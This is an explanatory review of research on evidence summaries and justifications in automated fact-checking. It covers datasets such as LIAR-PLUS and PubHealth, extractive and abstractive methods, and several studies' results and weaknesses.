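# What evidence summaries add to true-or-false verdicts in automated fact-checking

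## What does a true-or-false verdict leave out, and what is an evidence summary?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether public statements are true. Researchers build fact-checking systems because human fact-checkers, mostly journalists at specialist organisations, cannot keep up with the false statements that circulate online. A system takes in a claim (the single statement to be checked) and returns a verdict, or label, which may be true or false or a point on a longer scale. Many systems now also return an evidence summary, a short account of the evidence for and against the claim and how it bears on the verdict.

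### How a system reaches a verdict

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide automated fact-checking into four steps, and later surveys use much the same division. First, the system detects claims by searching speeches, articles or social media posts for statements that can be verified and are important enough to check. It then retrieves documents or passages as evidence from sources such as Wikipedia, news archives, scientific papers or the open web. Next, a model compares the claim with the evidence and predicts a verdict. Finally, the system produces a justification. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) treats justification as optional, included only in "explainable" fact-checking. It also notes that systems assume the retrieved documents are factual, so an unreliable document can undermine both the verdict and the justification.

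Most of the models that predict verdicts are neural networks, which are hard to interpret. In *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024) give this as a reason for systems to justify their verdicts. The technology for writing justifications has also become common. In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 199 papers and found that generative language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, were used throughout the process, from rewording a messy post as a checkable claim to writing the explanation. Designers generally intend these systems to support human decisions, not replace them.

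Verdict scales vary a good deal. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, compared twelve collections of checked claims, with anywhere from 2 to 40 labels. FEVER, a large collection of claims built from Wikipedia, has three: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact uses six:

- True: accurate, with nothing important missing.
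- Mostly True: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
- Half True: partly accurate, with important details missing or out of context.
- Mostly False: some element of truth, but critical facts ignored. (PolitiFact has also used the name Barely True, which survives in research data.)
- False: not accurate.
- Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous.

Fact-checkers know that such ratings are crude. Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), a first-person look back at the site, grants that reducing a complex check to "Half True" is subjective, but defends the practice as a service to people who will not read a 1,000-word article. Snopes' guide to its ratings, *Fact Check Ratings*, warns that a one-word assessment of a nuanced topic can mislead, and gives this as the reason the site offers more than two ratings.

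### The oil spill of 1969

In June 2010, while oil was still pouring from the Deepwater Horizon rig into the Gulf of Mexico, Eric Johnson, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, defended offshore drilling on a campaign blog. He wrote that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident was in 1969. Mariano (2010) checked the claim for PolitiFact in *Johnson says last major drilling spill was in 1969*.

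The main evidence was a report by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group. It listed the 1969 blowout off Santa Barbara, California, which spilled an estimated 100,000 barrels, as the largest from a marine well in the US and the seventh largest in the world. Two other American blowouts, both in 1970, ranked eighth and tenth. Six more after 1990 spilled nearly 13,700 barrels in total. Mariano also interviewed three scientists, who said that the harm a spill does has little to do with its volume.

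The article closes with about 80 words of reasoning, in four sentences, and then rates the claim False. Mariano grants that the nation's largest well blowout happened in 1969, but denies that it was the last major spill, since two of the world's largest followed in the US a year later. Mariano adds that experts agree far smaller spills have been devastating, so singling out 1969 makes no scientific sense.

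Someone who sees only the word "False" cannot tell whether Johnson got the year wrong, whether the Santa Barbara spill was smaller than people think, or whether the dispute is about something else. The four sentences show that the dispute is mostly about the word "major". They also identify the part of the claim that holds up and give two counterexamples that a reader could look up.

The closing sentences also leave out evidence that appears in the body of PolitiFact's article. Johnson's campaign had sent PolitiFact a 2008 newspaper article in which the Minerals Management Service, a federal agency, described Santa Barbara as the last "significant" drilling spill. That description supports Johnson's side. The body also describes two of the smaller but devastating spills that the scientists had in mind. One came from a ship that ran aground in Massachusetts and the other from a broken storage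 container in Panama, so neither was a drilling accident.

The example later appeared in a research paper with the wrong ruling. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) prints the claim, extracts from the article and the four sentences, and gives the ruling as Half-True. PolitiFact's own page rates the claim False, as does a roundup from the same week, *Fact-checking the oil spill* (Holan, 2010). The confusion may have arisen because a week later *Candidate* (Mariano, 2010) gave a Half True to a different sentence from the same blog post, about tankers spilling more often than rigs. A person shown only "Half-True" would have no reason to question it, but one who also read that the claim was "not factually correct" and "makes no sense" might well doubt the label.

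A "Half True" label shows that something is wrong with a claim, but not which part. *Where is your Evidence* (Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, 2018) reprints PolitiFact's check of a Florida Democratic Party advertisement that accused Rick Scott of cutting education to pay for tax breaks for big, well-connected corporations. PolitiFact rated the claim "Half True" because it found that some such companies did benefit, but so did many other kinds of business, and that the link between the education cuts and the tax cuts was murky.

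### What counts as an evidence summary

Researchers call Mariano's four sentences a gold justification, meaning a short explanation by a professional fact-checker that serves as the model answer for a machine. Alhindi and colleagues collected such texts for 12,836 PolitiFact claims in a dataset called LIAR-PLUS. They extracted the texts mechanically, taking the section headed "our ruling" or "summing up", or the last five sentences if an article had neither, and deleting the sentence containing the verdict and related words. They acknowledge that the results are noisy and sometimes miss part of the evidence.

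Even so, the extracted text carries a lot of information about the verdict. Alhindi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose among the six ratings. Given only the wording of the claim, it scored 0.25 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adding the justification, with the verdict removed, raised the score to 0.37. That is still poor, and this was a 2018 classifier, not a human reader.

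In the version of LIAR-PLUS that Atanasova and colleagues used, the full article averages 904 words and the justification 89. To attempt that tenfold reduction, a system can copy sentences from the article, which produces an extractive summary, or use a language model to write new ones, which produces an abstractive summary. For the oil-spill claim, an extractive summary might contain Mariano's sentence about the two 1970 blowouts and the one about the three scientists. Researchers commonly score both kinds with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the gold justification.

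A summary is faithful if the evidence it claims to summarise supports everything in it. Faithfulness is separate from whether the verdict is right. A summary stating that the 1970 blowouts were bigger than Santa Barbara would be unfaithful to the petroleum institute's report, even though the verdict "False" would still be right. A faithful summary of bad evidence may also support a wrong verdict.

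An evidence summary differs from other outputs that are also called explanations, such as confidence scores and highlighting. A confidence score is a number that shows how confident the model is in its verdict but gives no reasons. Highlighting marks the words in a source document that most influenced the model's calculation. Kotonya and Toni describe systems that do this with attention weights, internal numbers that set how much each word counts, and note that researchers disagree about whether such weights explain anything. With either output, the reader still has to work out what the evidence shows.

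An evidence summary also differs from an account of how the model works inside. Kotonya and Toni use "interpretability" for the means of analysing a model's decision-making, which may make sense only to specialists, and "explainability" for a model's ability to give a rationale. An evidence summary is a form of explainability and need not reveal how the model made its decision. For instance, a model might rate a politician's claim largely from that politician's past record, while a separate component writes a sound summary of the documents. The summary would be faithful to the evidence but would misrepresent how the system arrived at its label. Some studies, including the interview study below, instead use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy about the model's workings.

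Much of this research starts from finished fact-checks. A LIAR-PLUS system, for example, condenses an article in which a journalist has already found the sources, weighed them and made the argument. A system that does well on this dataset is therefore good at shortening someone else's reasoning. A new claim comes with no such article, so a system working from raw documents has to do more of the journalist's work itself.

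### What professional fact-checkers want to see

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers by video in June and July 2024, for about an hour each. The five women and five men came from Europe, Africa, Asia, North America and South America and had between 2 and 12 years in the job. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists. The sample is small and all the interviews were in English, but the profession is also small, with 439 independent fact-checking projects worldwide in May 2024. The complaints about particular tools date from mid-2024.

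Two of the Polish interviewees defended labels such as "true" and "half-true" because people grasp them instantly, but both also thought that labels gloss over nuance. One of them, who directs a fact-checking organisation, said labels "make reality much simpler than it is" and would rather have readers remember a sentence, for example that a claim goes against the most recent reports. Some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, already publish verdicts as sentences. But the director also saw a danger that a loaded verb in such a sentence could sway readers in a way that a bare rating does not. The director said that a tool that only labelled things true or false, with no explanation, "would be censorship".

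Warren and colleagues sort what the interviewees wanted from an automated verdict into the why, the how and the who. The why is the link between the evidence and the verdict. Fact-checkers asked for the sources and for pointers to the exact passage, video frame or stretch of audio that mattered. Confidence scores alone did not satisfy them. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another would welcome a 70% confidence score that came with a reason, such as a key report coming from a scientist with a string of retracted papers, but would trust a system that gave only a percentage less than one that gave none.

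The fact-checkers used "the how" to mean the steps of the search, in terms a journalist would recognise: which posts the tool looked through, over what period, and with which keywords. They publish their own work so that readers can retrace it, and they expected the same of a tool. "The who" covers the people behind a tool and the data it was trained on. Seven of the ten fact-checkers raised this, some because they had seen tools fail on African accents or in languages other than English.

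An evidence summary of the LIAR-PLUS kind explains part of why a claim received its verdict, but very little else that fact-checkers want explained. It most resembles the list of arguments that one Polish fact-checker described putting at the top of an article. The arguments must lead to the rating at the bottom, and if they don't, the team stops and reworks the article. However, these fact-checkers are experts who intend to check the machine's work, and their wanting an explanation doesn't show that it helps. Warren and colleagues also point out that fact-checkers need different explanations from the ones they write for the public.

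### Three benefits to keep apart

The most obvious benefit of an evidence summary would be that its readers more often believe true claims and disbelieve false ones. To measure this, researchers have to compare these readers with people who saw only the verdict (the label-only condition), because a verdict alone already changes minds.

A summary might also help people judge when to trust the system, so that they accept its correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones. This benefit can shrink as the first one grows. If a system is right nine times out of ten, a summary that makes everyone follow it more closely will improve their average judgement of claims, but it will also lead them to accept more of the wrong verdicts, which researchers call over-reliance. In the example of the misprinted oil-spill label, the text could help prevent this because it gives the reader grounds to doubt the rating.

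Whether a summary saves time depends on what the person would otherwise have read and what they do next. Reading 89 words is much quicker than reading 904, but slower than reading one. An American journalist in the interviews said that if an AI tool supplied sources for its verdict, "I would still click through to each of those sources".

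## How does a system build a summary by selecting sentences?

The simplest way to summarise a fact-check is to copy a few of its sentences. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues built the first system that did this to explain verdicts. Their language model is very small by current standards, but several later studies adopted the way they framed the task.

The researchers needed claims that came with both a full article and a short human explanation. This ruled out larger datasets such as FEVER, so they used LIAR-PLUS. After dropping the shortest articles, they had 10,146 claims for training, 1,278 for tuning and 1,255 for testing. The articles averaged 904 words, or about 39 sentences, and the explanations averaged 89 words, or about four sentences. Such datasets were scarce, and Augenstein, one of the researchers, called for larger ones in the thesis *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021).

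### Choosing the sentences to learn from

A model that selects sentences has to learn from examples of good selections. PolitiFact's journalists wrote their justifications in new words, so their work contained no such examples. Atanasova and colleagues therefore created examples automatically, by picking the four sentences in each article whose wording was closest to the gold justification. They measured closeness with ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

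The search was greedy, meaning that the program took the best sentence first, then repeatedly added whichever sentence improved the match most. An article of 39 sentences contains 82,251 possible sets of four. A greedy search needs only about 150 comparisons, though it can miss the best set. Researchers call the chosen sentences oracle sentences because picking them this way requires already having the justification.

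One claim, which PolitiFact rated False, was that the Milwaukee County bus system had "among the highest fares in the nation". According to the justification, the $2.25 cash fare was not at the top, fares elsewhere reached $4, and regular riders with a smart card paid $1.75, which made Milwaukee about average. The four oracle sentences contain the claim, the $1.75 fare, the fact that nine cities on a list charged more than $2.25, and the fact that Nashville was the most expensive at $4. They include all the prices but omit that Milwaukee was about average.

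One of those four sentences only repeats the claim. This is a side effect of matching words, since PolitiFact's justifications usually begin by restating the claim. *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023) found that on average about 65% of a claim's wording reappears, in order, in PolitiFact's closing explanation. A sentence that quotes the claim therefore matches well, even though it adds nothing for someone who has just read the claim.

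Some of the gold justifications were poor examples. Russo and colleagues discarded those taken from an article's last five sentences because they judged them too weak, which left 6,451 of the dataset's 12,836 claims. Atanasova and colleagues print a justification that ends by inviting readers to comment on a newspaper's website.

### Scoring the sentences

The system uses DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's BERT language model, to process the claim and the article and turn each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. A second, small network converts each list into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the sentence is to be an oracle sentence. The model is trained to give oracle sentences a score of 1 and all others a score of 0. For a new article, the system keeps the four sentences with the highest scores.

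DistilBERT can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and most of the articles are longer. So the researchers fed it overlapping stretches of 300 tokens and averaged the results in the overlaps.

The system scores sentences one by one, so it can choose two that make the same point. Marco Rubio claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. For this claim, the system chose two sentences in which Rubio makes the claim and none about whether he was right.

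### Learning the summary and the verdict together

Atanasova and colleagues also trained a DistilBERT model to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings. They then built a joint model in which a single DistilBERT serves both tasks. Its output passes through layers that hold some features for selecting sentences and others for predicting the verdict, and that learn how much each task should borrow from the other. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, or measures of error:

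total loss = 0.9 × summary loss + 0.1 × verdict loss

The researchers tried various weights and got the best results when the weights brought the two losses to roughly the same size, so the weights do not mean that the summary mattered nine times as much.

Sharing might help with both tasks. Learning to find oracle sentences points the model to the parts of a long article that resemble the journalist's conclusion, which should help it predict the rating. Learning to predict the rating may in turn lead the model to favour sentences that bear on whether the claim is true.

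The researchers illustrate the second effect with a claim that Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress and had missed nearly 17% of House votes in one quarter. PolitiFact rated it Mostly True. The summary from the model trained only to select sentences ended with the question of whether Moore really was the "most absent" and did not answer it. The joint model selected a sentence saying that the missed votes put Moore at the top of the state's eight-member delegation. Across the test set, however, the joint model's summaries overlapped slightly less with the gold justifications than the other model's did.

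Even in the joint model, the verdict does not depend on the summary. The part that predicts the verdict uses the whole article and is not given the other part's selection of four sentences. The system could therefore print "False" above four sentences that support the claim.

### What the verdict scores imply

Atanasova and colleagues scored the verdicts with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six ratings and counts each rating equally.

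| Input to the verdict model | Macro F1 on test claims |
|---|---|
| Details such as the speaker's name and party (an earlier model) | 0.274 |
| The four oracle sentences | 0.300 |
| The full article | 0.313 |
| The full article, with joint training | 0.323 |
| The gold justification | 0.443 |

Joint training raised the score by 0.01. The researchers give no margin of error for these scores, so this is weak evidence that learning to explain a verdict helps a model predict it.

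The gold justification made a much bigger difference, raising the score by 0.13 over an article that is ten times as long and already contains more than 70% of the justification's words. The justification adds the journalist's closing argument, which the researchers had cut from the article. Part of the gain may also come from phrases left in the justifications that hint at the rating, such as "not factually correct".

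The oracle sentences come close to the best match that copying can achieve, but a classifier scored slightly lower with them than with the full article, and far lower than with the justification. Copying preserved the facts but lost much of the reasoning that connects them to the verdict, which is a large part of what a summary could add to a label. Human readers may be better than a classifier at filling in the missing reasoning.

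### Real sentences, missing context

When a system copies sentences, it cannot invent a figure or change a name within them, and a reader can find each one in the article and check what surrounds it. However, this only traces the summary back to the fact-check. To reach the petroleum institute's report on oil spills, a reader would still have to follow the journalist's references.

The disadvantage is that a selected sentence can be unclear without the sentences around it. For example, PolitiFact rated Half True the claim that Florida's newly elected Republican governor had paid campaign staff with American Express gift cards. The oracle text for this claim begins "It's a simpler and quicker way of compensating short-term help", without indicating what "it" is or who is speaking. It later quotes someone called Palecheck, who is never introduced. Because this text was a training target, a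 model that learned its task perfectly would produce the same confusing text.

Problems like these are common in extractive summaries. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made from 100 news articles. Annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. In 15.4%, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear referent, and in 10.7%, a connecting word such as "but" appeared without the sentence it referred back to. In 4.9%, the summary misled readers in other ways, for example through a biased selection. One summary of an article about Mount Everest joined fragments so that 200 climbers seemed to have died while cleaning up rubbish, when they had died trying to reach the summit.

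The two methods that picked text to maximise ROUGE against a reference summary performed worst. Atanasova and colleagues chose their training targets in much the same way. The best method copied the first three sentences of the article. The articles were ordinary news stories, so the rates for fact-checks may differ. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier studies found more faults in abstractive summaries of similar articles.

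Two members of the original team tried to repair the choppy text in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2021), which describes purely extractive explanations as "often disjoint and non-fluent". Their program repeatedly inserts, deletes or moves a phrase in the selected sentences. It scores each edited version for fluency, brevity and closeness to the original meaning, and generally keeps an edit only if the score is high enough. A second language model then paraphrases the result. On LIAR-PLUS, this raised the average score on a standard readability scale from 58.8 to 66.3, or from "fairly difficult" to plain English.

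But once the selected sentences are edited, they are no longer guaranteed to match the source. One of the test claims was that the media had covered up an attack by Muslim men on hikers in California. The selected text reported no evidence of a crime by any of the men police had detained. After editing and paraphrasing, it reported no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers", who were the supposed victims.

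### An input that already contains the answer

A more basic objection is that the system assumes a finished fact-check, which a new claim does not have. Once one exists, the verdict is already known. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026), which describes an entry in a fact-checking competition, calls the assumption "unrealistic". Atanasova and colleagues themselves named using evidence from the web as the obvious next step.

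Switching to other documents is difficult because, according to Guo and colleagues, a justification has to explain how the evidence was used and show the reasoning that leads to the verdict. An extractive system can do this only if someone has already written the reasoning down. PolitiFact's oil-spill article contains sentences about whether a spill's volume determines its harm because Mariano asked three scientists about it. A system that had only the petroleum institute's report could copy the list of blowouts, but the report is unlikely to contain a sentence relating them to Eric Johnson's claim.

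Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, measured how much models rely on the fact-checker's commentary. Their annotators went through 2,982 PolitiFact articles by hand and deleted statements of the verdict, along with interpretation that linked the facts. For instance, they cut the statement that a photograph of a car crash was "being mischaracterized". The deletions shortened the articles by about 18%.

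Three small language models then chose among five ratings, with and without the commentary. Without it, macro F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.20 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.48 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.37 to 0.26 for Mistral-7B. Because the annotators removed both verdicts and reasoning, the experiment cannot show how much of the fall comes from each. It may also understate how hard it is to rate a new claim, since a journalist had already found the remaining facts and judged them relevant.

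Larger models show a similar dependence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, none newer than early 2025, on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Standard models that saw only the claim and its source scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the first three results for 96% of claims.

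DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. Their experiment does not establish this, because a model could score highly by copying the rating. Web search improved GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it may also have let the model copy ratings, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

In response, Russo and colleagues kept the finished article as input but selected sentences from it before a language model wrote the summary. This produced better summaries than selection or writing alone, provided that the program chose sentences by their similarity to the claim and kept them in their original order. Other researchers replaced the article with source documents but still used selection to decide what the language model reads.

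Truong and Tian's system works from the sources that fact-checkers cited. It groups related documents and compares their sentences with the claim. It takes the best-matching sentence from every source in each group, then adds other close matches up to a limit of ten. A language model, Llama 3.1, writes an article from this selection. Truong and Tian also give the model the fact-checkers' verdict so that it writes towards a known conclusion.

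## How does a system write a summary in its own words?

Sentences copied from a fact-check often lack the reasoning that connects the facts to the verdict. An abstractive system uses a language model to write new sentences, so it can supply that reasoning. It can also explain technical terms and identify the person a pronoun like "he" refers to, but it may invent content.

### Learning from journalists' explanations

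In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) built an early abstractive system. They chose public health because its jargon makes claims hard for laypeople to follow, and they expected rewritten explanations to be easier to understand than copied ones. Their dataset, PubHealth, contains 11,832 claims labeled true, false, mixture or unproven. Each claim comes with a full article and a shorter text used as the gold justification.

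About a third of the claims are headlines from the Associated Press and Reuters, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true. For these, the "justification" is a summary of the news story. For example, the text accompanying the headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths" says that a man who lost his wife and son to tainted heparin, a blood thinner, urged lawmakers to protect other patients. This adds detail but gives no reason to believe the headline, so a model trained on such examples is partly learning to summarise news.

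The system has two models. The verdict model ranks the article's sentences by their similarity to the claim, keeps the top five and predicts a label. Its best version scored 0.71 on macro F1. The explanation model receives the claim and every sentence of the article. Kotonya and Toni took a model already trained to summarise news stories and trained it further on journalists' explanations. It learns both to extract the sentences that matter and to rewrite them in new words.

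Neither model receives the other's output, so here too the label and the explanation can contradict each other. Most explainable systems of the time linked the two tasks more closely. Seven of the ten listed in Kotonya and Toni's survey from the same year predicted the verdict and extracted the explanation jointly. Kotonya and Toni left the problem of matching PubHealth's explanations to its labels for future work.

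The writing was also unreliable. One false claim was that under Obamacare, patients aged 76 and older had to be admitted to hospital by their own doctor for Medicare to pay. A version of the model trained on general fact-checks wrote, under "What's true", that nothing in the law requires this. Under "What's false", it wrote that no rule sets an upper age limit for Medicare. Both statements count against the claim, so the model had copied a layout that Snopes uses without using the headings correctly. A version trained on PubHealth wrote that the law does not require Medicare to admit patients "after paying the Part B deductible", which has nothing to do with the claim.

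### Editing sentences instead of writing them

Training a model to write explanations takes many examples and a lot of computing power. The post-editing program of Jolly and colleagues, which reworks already selected sentences, avoids this by trial and error. It picks each phrase and each kind of edit at random. To insert a word, it puts a blank before the phrase and has a language model fill it in. To reorder, it tries out several new arrangements and keeps the most fluent one. The score for each result is a product:

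score = fluency × preserved meaning × brevity × number of names

Exponents weight most of these factors, and each kind of edit has its own threshold for the ratio of the new score to the old one.

To measure how much meaning is preserved, the program compares numerical representations of the keywords and of the whole text. Two texts can be close on this measure and still differ on a crucial fact. For example, one claim was that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have to stop calling COVID-19 an epidemic because the death rate was so low. The selected sentences included a CDC statement that deaths had fallen since the previous week but remained at the epidemic threshold and would probably rise. The program deleted everything after "but", and the paraphrasing model then completed the sentence with "but that's what the latest CDC statement says". The result was fluent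 but omitted the strongest evidence against the claim.

Jolly and colleagues also tested whether people could work out the verdict from the explanation. Annotators saw a claim and an explanation without the label, and answered "true", "false" or "insufficient". For each dataset, two annotators each judged 30 explanations of each type, giving 60 answers per type.

| Dataset and answer | Selected sentences | After editing and paraphrasing |
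|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS: matched the verdict | 31 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| LIAR-PLUS: "insufficient" | 10 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| PubHealth: matched the verdict | 36 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| PubHealth: "insufficient" | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Jolly and colleagues conclude that the edited explanations were the most useful for predicting the verdict. The counts do not support this, since annotators on both datasets matched the verdict slightly less often after editing. Their percentages for LIAR-PLUS leave out the "insufficient" answers, which became more common after editing. However, the differences are too small to show that editing did harm. On PubHealth, where the annotators always chose true or false, they did little better than chance. Nobody judged the claims without an explanation, so the test does not measure how much either version helped.

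### Writing from source documents

JustiLM, a system by Zeng and Gao (2024), retrieves documents related to a claim and uses a language model to write a justification from them. It does not need a finished article about the claim, as PubHealth's explanation model and the post-editing program do. Truong and Tian describe the fact-check article as only an additional training signal. Articles about old claims show which facts a journalist used and how they led to the verdict, so the model can learn how to get from sources to a conclusion when it has only the retrieved documents for a new claim. Zeng and Gao took their gold justifications from the concluding paragraphs of published fact-checks, so the target is still a journalist's reasoning.

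Today's large language models can write a justification without special training if a developer gives them instructions, the claim and the evidence. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) describes such prompts for French and German claims, which the researchers tried on Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt also contains the verdict, and the model is told to reason from the claim, through the cited evidence, to a "label-consistent conclusion". Other researchers leave the verdict to the model. *Tell Me Why* (2024) describes an evaluation in which language models both judged public health claims and explained their judgements.

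### Handling evidence that conflicts

Documents from the open web often disagree. A model that summarises them all together may follow the majority, even if most of the documents repeat the same rumour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, give the example of a false claim on the Chinese social network Weibo that linked salt to cancer. Of four reports about it, two briefly mentioned the risk, one echoed the claim, and the fourth gave detailed evidence against it. A model that counted these reports instead of comparing their quality would favour the claim.

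Their system, L-Defense, therefore collects evidence for each side. It splits the reports into sentences, and a small language model scores how strongly each sentence suggests that the claim is true and, separately, how strongly it suggests that the claim is false. The model learned to do this from the verdicts on whole claims, without labels for individual sentences. For mixed verdicts, the training target was half true and half false. The system keeps the ten highest-scoring sentences for each side.

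A large language model then writes two short rationales, one for the label "true" and one for "false". Each prompt contains the claim, the label and the ten sentences that favour that label. Finally, a second small model predicts the verdict from the claim and both rationales. The reader sees the rationale for that verdict, or both rationales if the verdict is "half".

On one test claim, L-Defense gave a better verdict than ChatGPT but a weaker explanation of what was wrong with the claim. The claim blamed Barack Obama's administration for the shortage of N95 masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Snopes gave it a mixed rating because the national stockpile had not recovered from the 2009 swine flu outbreak, but the Trump administration had also failed to refill it. L-Defense correctly predicted "half". Its case for "true" cited the small size of the stockpile and a Trump administration official,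 who had an interest in blaming Obama. Its case for "false", as Wang and colleagues print it, was that critics accused Trump of shifting the blame and that the sentences contained no concrete evidence about Obama's actions. It did not mention Trump's failure to refill the stockpile. ChatGPT, given all the reports at once, did mention this failure but labelled the claim false.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed to the verdict. These are the scores on 200 Snopes claims with three possible labels, using Llama 2 to write the rationales:

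| Version of the system | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.60 |
| Random sentences instead of the best ten for each side | 0.56 |
| No evidence sentences in the prompts | 0.53 |
| Selected sentences passed to the final model without rationales | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT, not the trained model, chooses between the rationales | 0.30 |

Writing the two cases seems to have helped more than sorting the sentences, although a gap of 0.04 on 200 claims could easily be chance. ChatGPT's poor result as a judge is from a 2023 version, and current models are much more capable.

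The method relies on the assumption that the true side will have more informative and better-reasoned evidence. This seems reasonable for rumours that people repeat without adding anything. It is less safe when someone has built a detailed case for a falsehood, or when a true claim is so new that little has been written about it.

### Explaining why a model is unsure

L-Defense settles a conflict by choosing one side. In most cases the reader then no longer sees the losing argument and cannot tell whether the decision was close. A confidence score would show this, but fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues complained that a bare number comes without reasons. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that identifies which pieces of evidence make the model unsure. In the main experiments, the model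 receives a claim and two passages of evidence, and its verdict can be "supports", "refutes" or "neutral". CLUE works in four steps.

1. **Measure the uncertainty.** The model assigns a probability to each verdict, and CLUE calculates the entropy of the three probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, so the model is nearly certain. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10.
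2. **Find related phrases.** CLUE examines the attention weights in the part of the model's final layer that matters most for its answer. These weights link words in the claim to words in each passage, and words in one passage to words in the other. A clustering algorithm groups closely linked words into pairs of phrases and gives each pair an importance score.
3. **Label the relationships.** Another language model, GPT-4o, marks each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
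4. **Write the explanation.** The original model receives the three most important pairs and a few worked examples. It states its verdict, then explains how the agreements and conflicts affect its confidence.

A second variant of CLUE also changes the model's calculations as it writes. In 100 of the model's attention components, it cuts the weight on all words outside the chosen phrases by a factor of 100 relative to the weight on those phrases, so that the phrases have more influence on what the model writes.

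Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflected what made the model uncertain. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the entropy changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. If explanations are accurate about the model, they should mention words that change its uncertainty more often than words that do not. The researchers expressed this as a correlation, where 0 means the explanations mention both kinds equally often.

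The test covered three models and two datasets. With plain prompting, which simply asked a model to point out conflicting or supporting evidence, the correlation between the explanations and the model's uncertainty was below zero in all six cases, between −0.03 and −0.13. With CLUE it was above zero every time but still weak, never exceeding 0.10. Even in the best case, the explanations mentioned only 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE had found and included in the prompt. Human raters nevertheless preferred CLUE's explanations to those from plain prompting.

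Several things could explain this. Some of the phrases CLUE extracts are fragments, and GPT-4o sometimes labels their relationship wrongly. GPT-4o may also label two phrases as conflicting when the original model did not treat them that way. The models had only 9 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might follow the instructions better. But CLUE needs access to a model's internal weights, so outside researchers cannot apply it to closed models such as Gemini.

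### Generating a whole article

Altoe, Pinto and Pinto describe a more ambitious system in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025. The system covers everything from searching for evidence to writing an article about the verdict.

The system first prompts GPT-4o to break the claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five assuming the claim is true and five assuming it is false. One claim was that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying COVID-related federal unemployment benefits. A question from the "true" set asks whether Wisconsin was the last, and one from the "false" set asks whether records show another state starting later.

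For each question, the system searches the web and takes the top ten pages, leaving out fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim. It summarises each page and merges the summaries into one explanation. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers the question "yes", "no" or "unverified", using only that explanation.

The system counts the three kinds of answer in each set of five questions. A classifier uses the six counts to assign one of PolitiFact's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then writes a full article from the questions, the explanations and the rating. A last step condenses the article into a summary. The process takes about 15 minutes per claim on an ordinary laptop.

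The classifier receives only the counts, not the evidence. One answer naming a later state would be enough to refute the claim that Wisconsin was the last, but the classifier gives that answer no more weight than any other in the same set. The article may well present the answer as decisive, although the system did not treat it that way in reaching its verdict.

Altoe and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.80 on political claims, compared with 0.68 for an earlier system. They count a rating as correct if it is no more than one step from PolitiFact's. This measure is generous, because a program that always answered "Half True" would be counted correct for three of the six ratings.

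They then recruited 103 journalists online, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience. The journalists rated the system's questions, explanations and summaries for five claims, mostly on five-point scales. The summaries averaged 3.6 for covering all aspects of the claim and 3.57 for supporting the verdict. The journalists also compared the system's summaries with ones by professional fact-checkers. They rated the system's summary more credible and rigorous in 60% of the ratings, and rated the two equal in another 21%.

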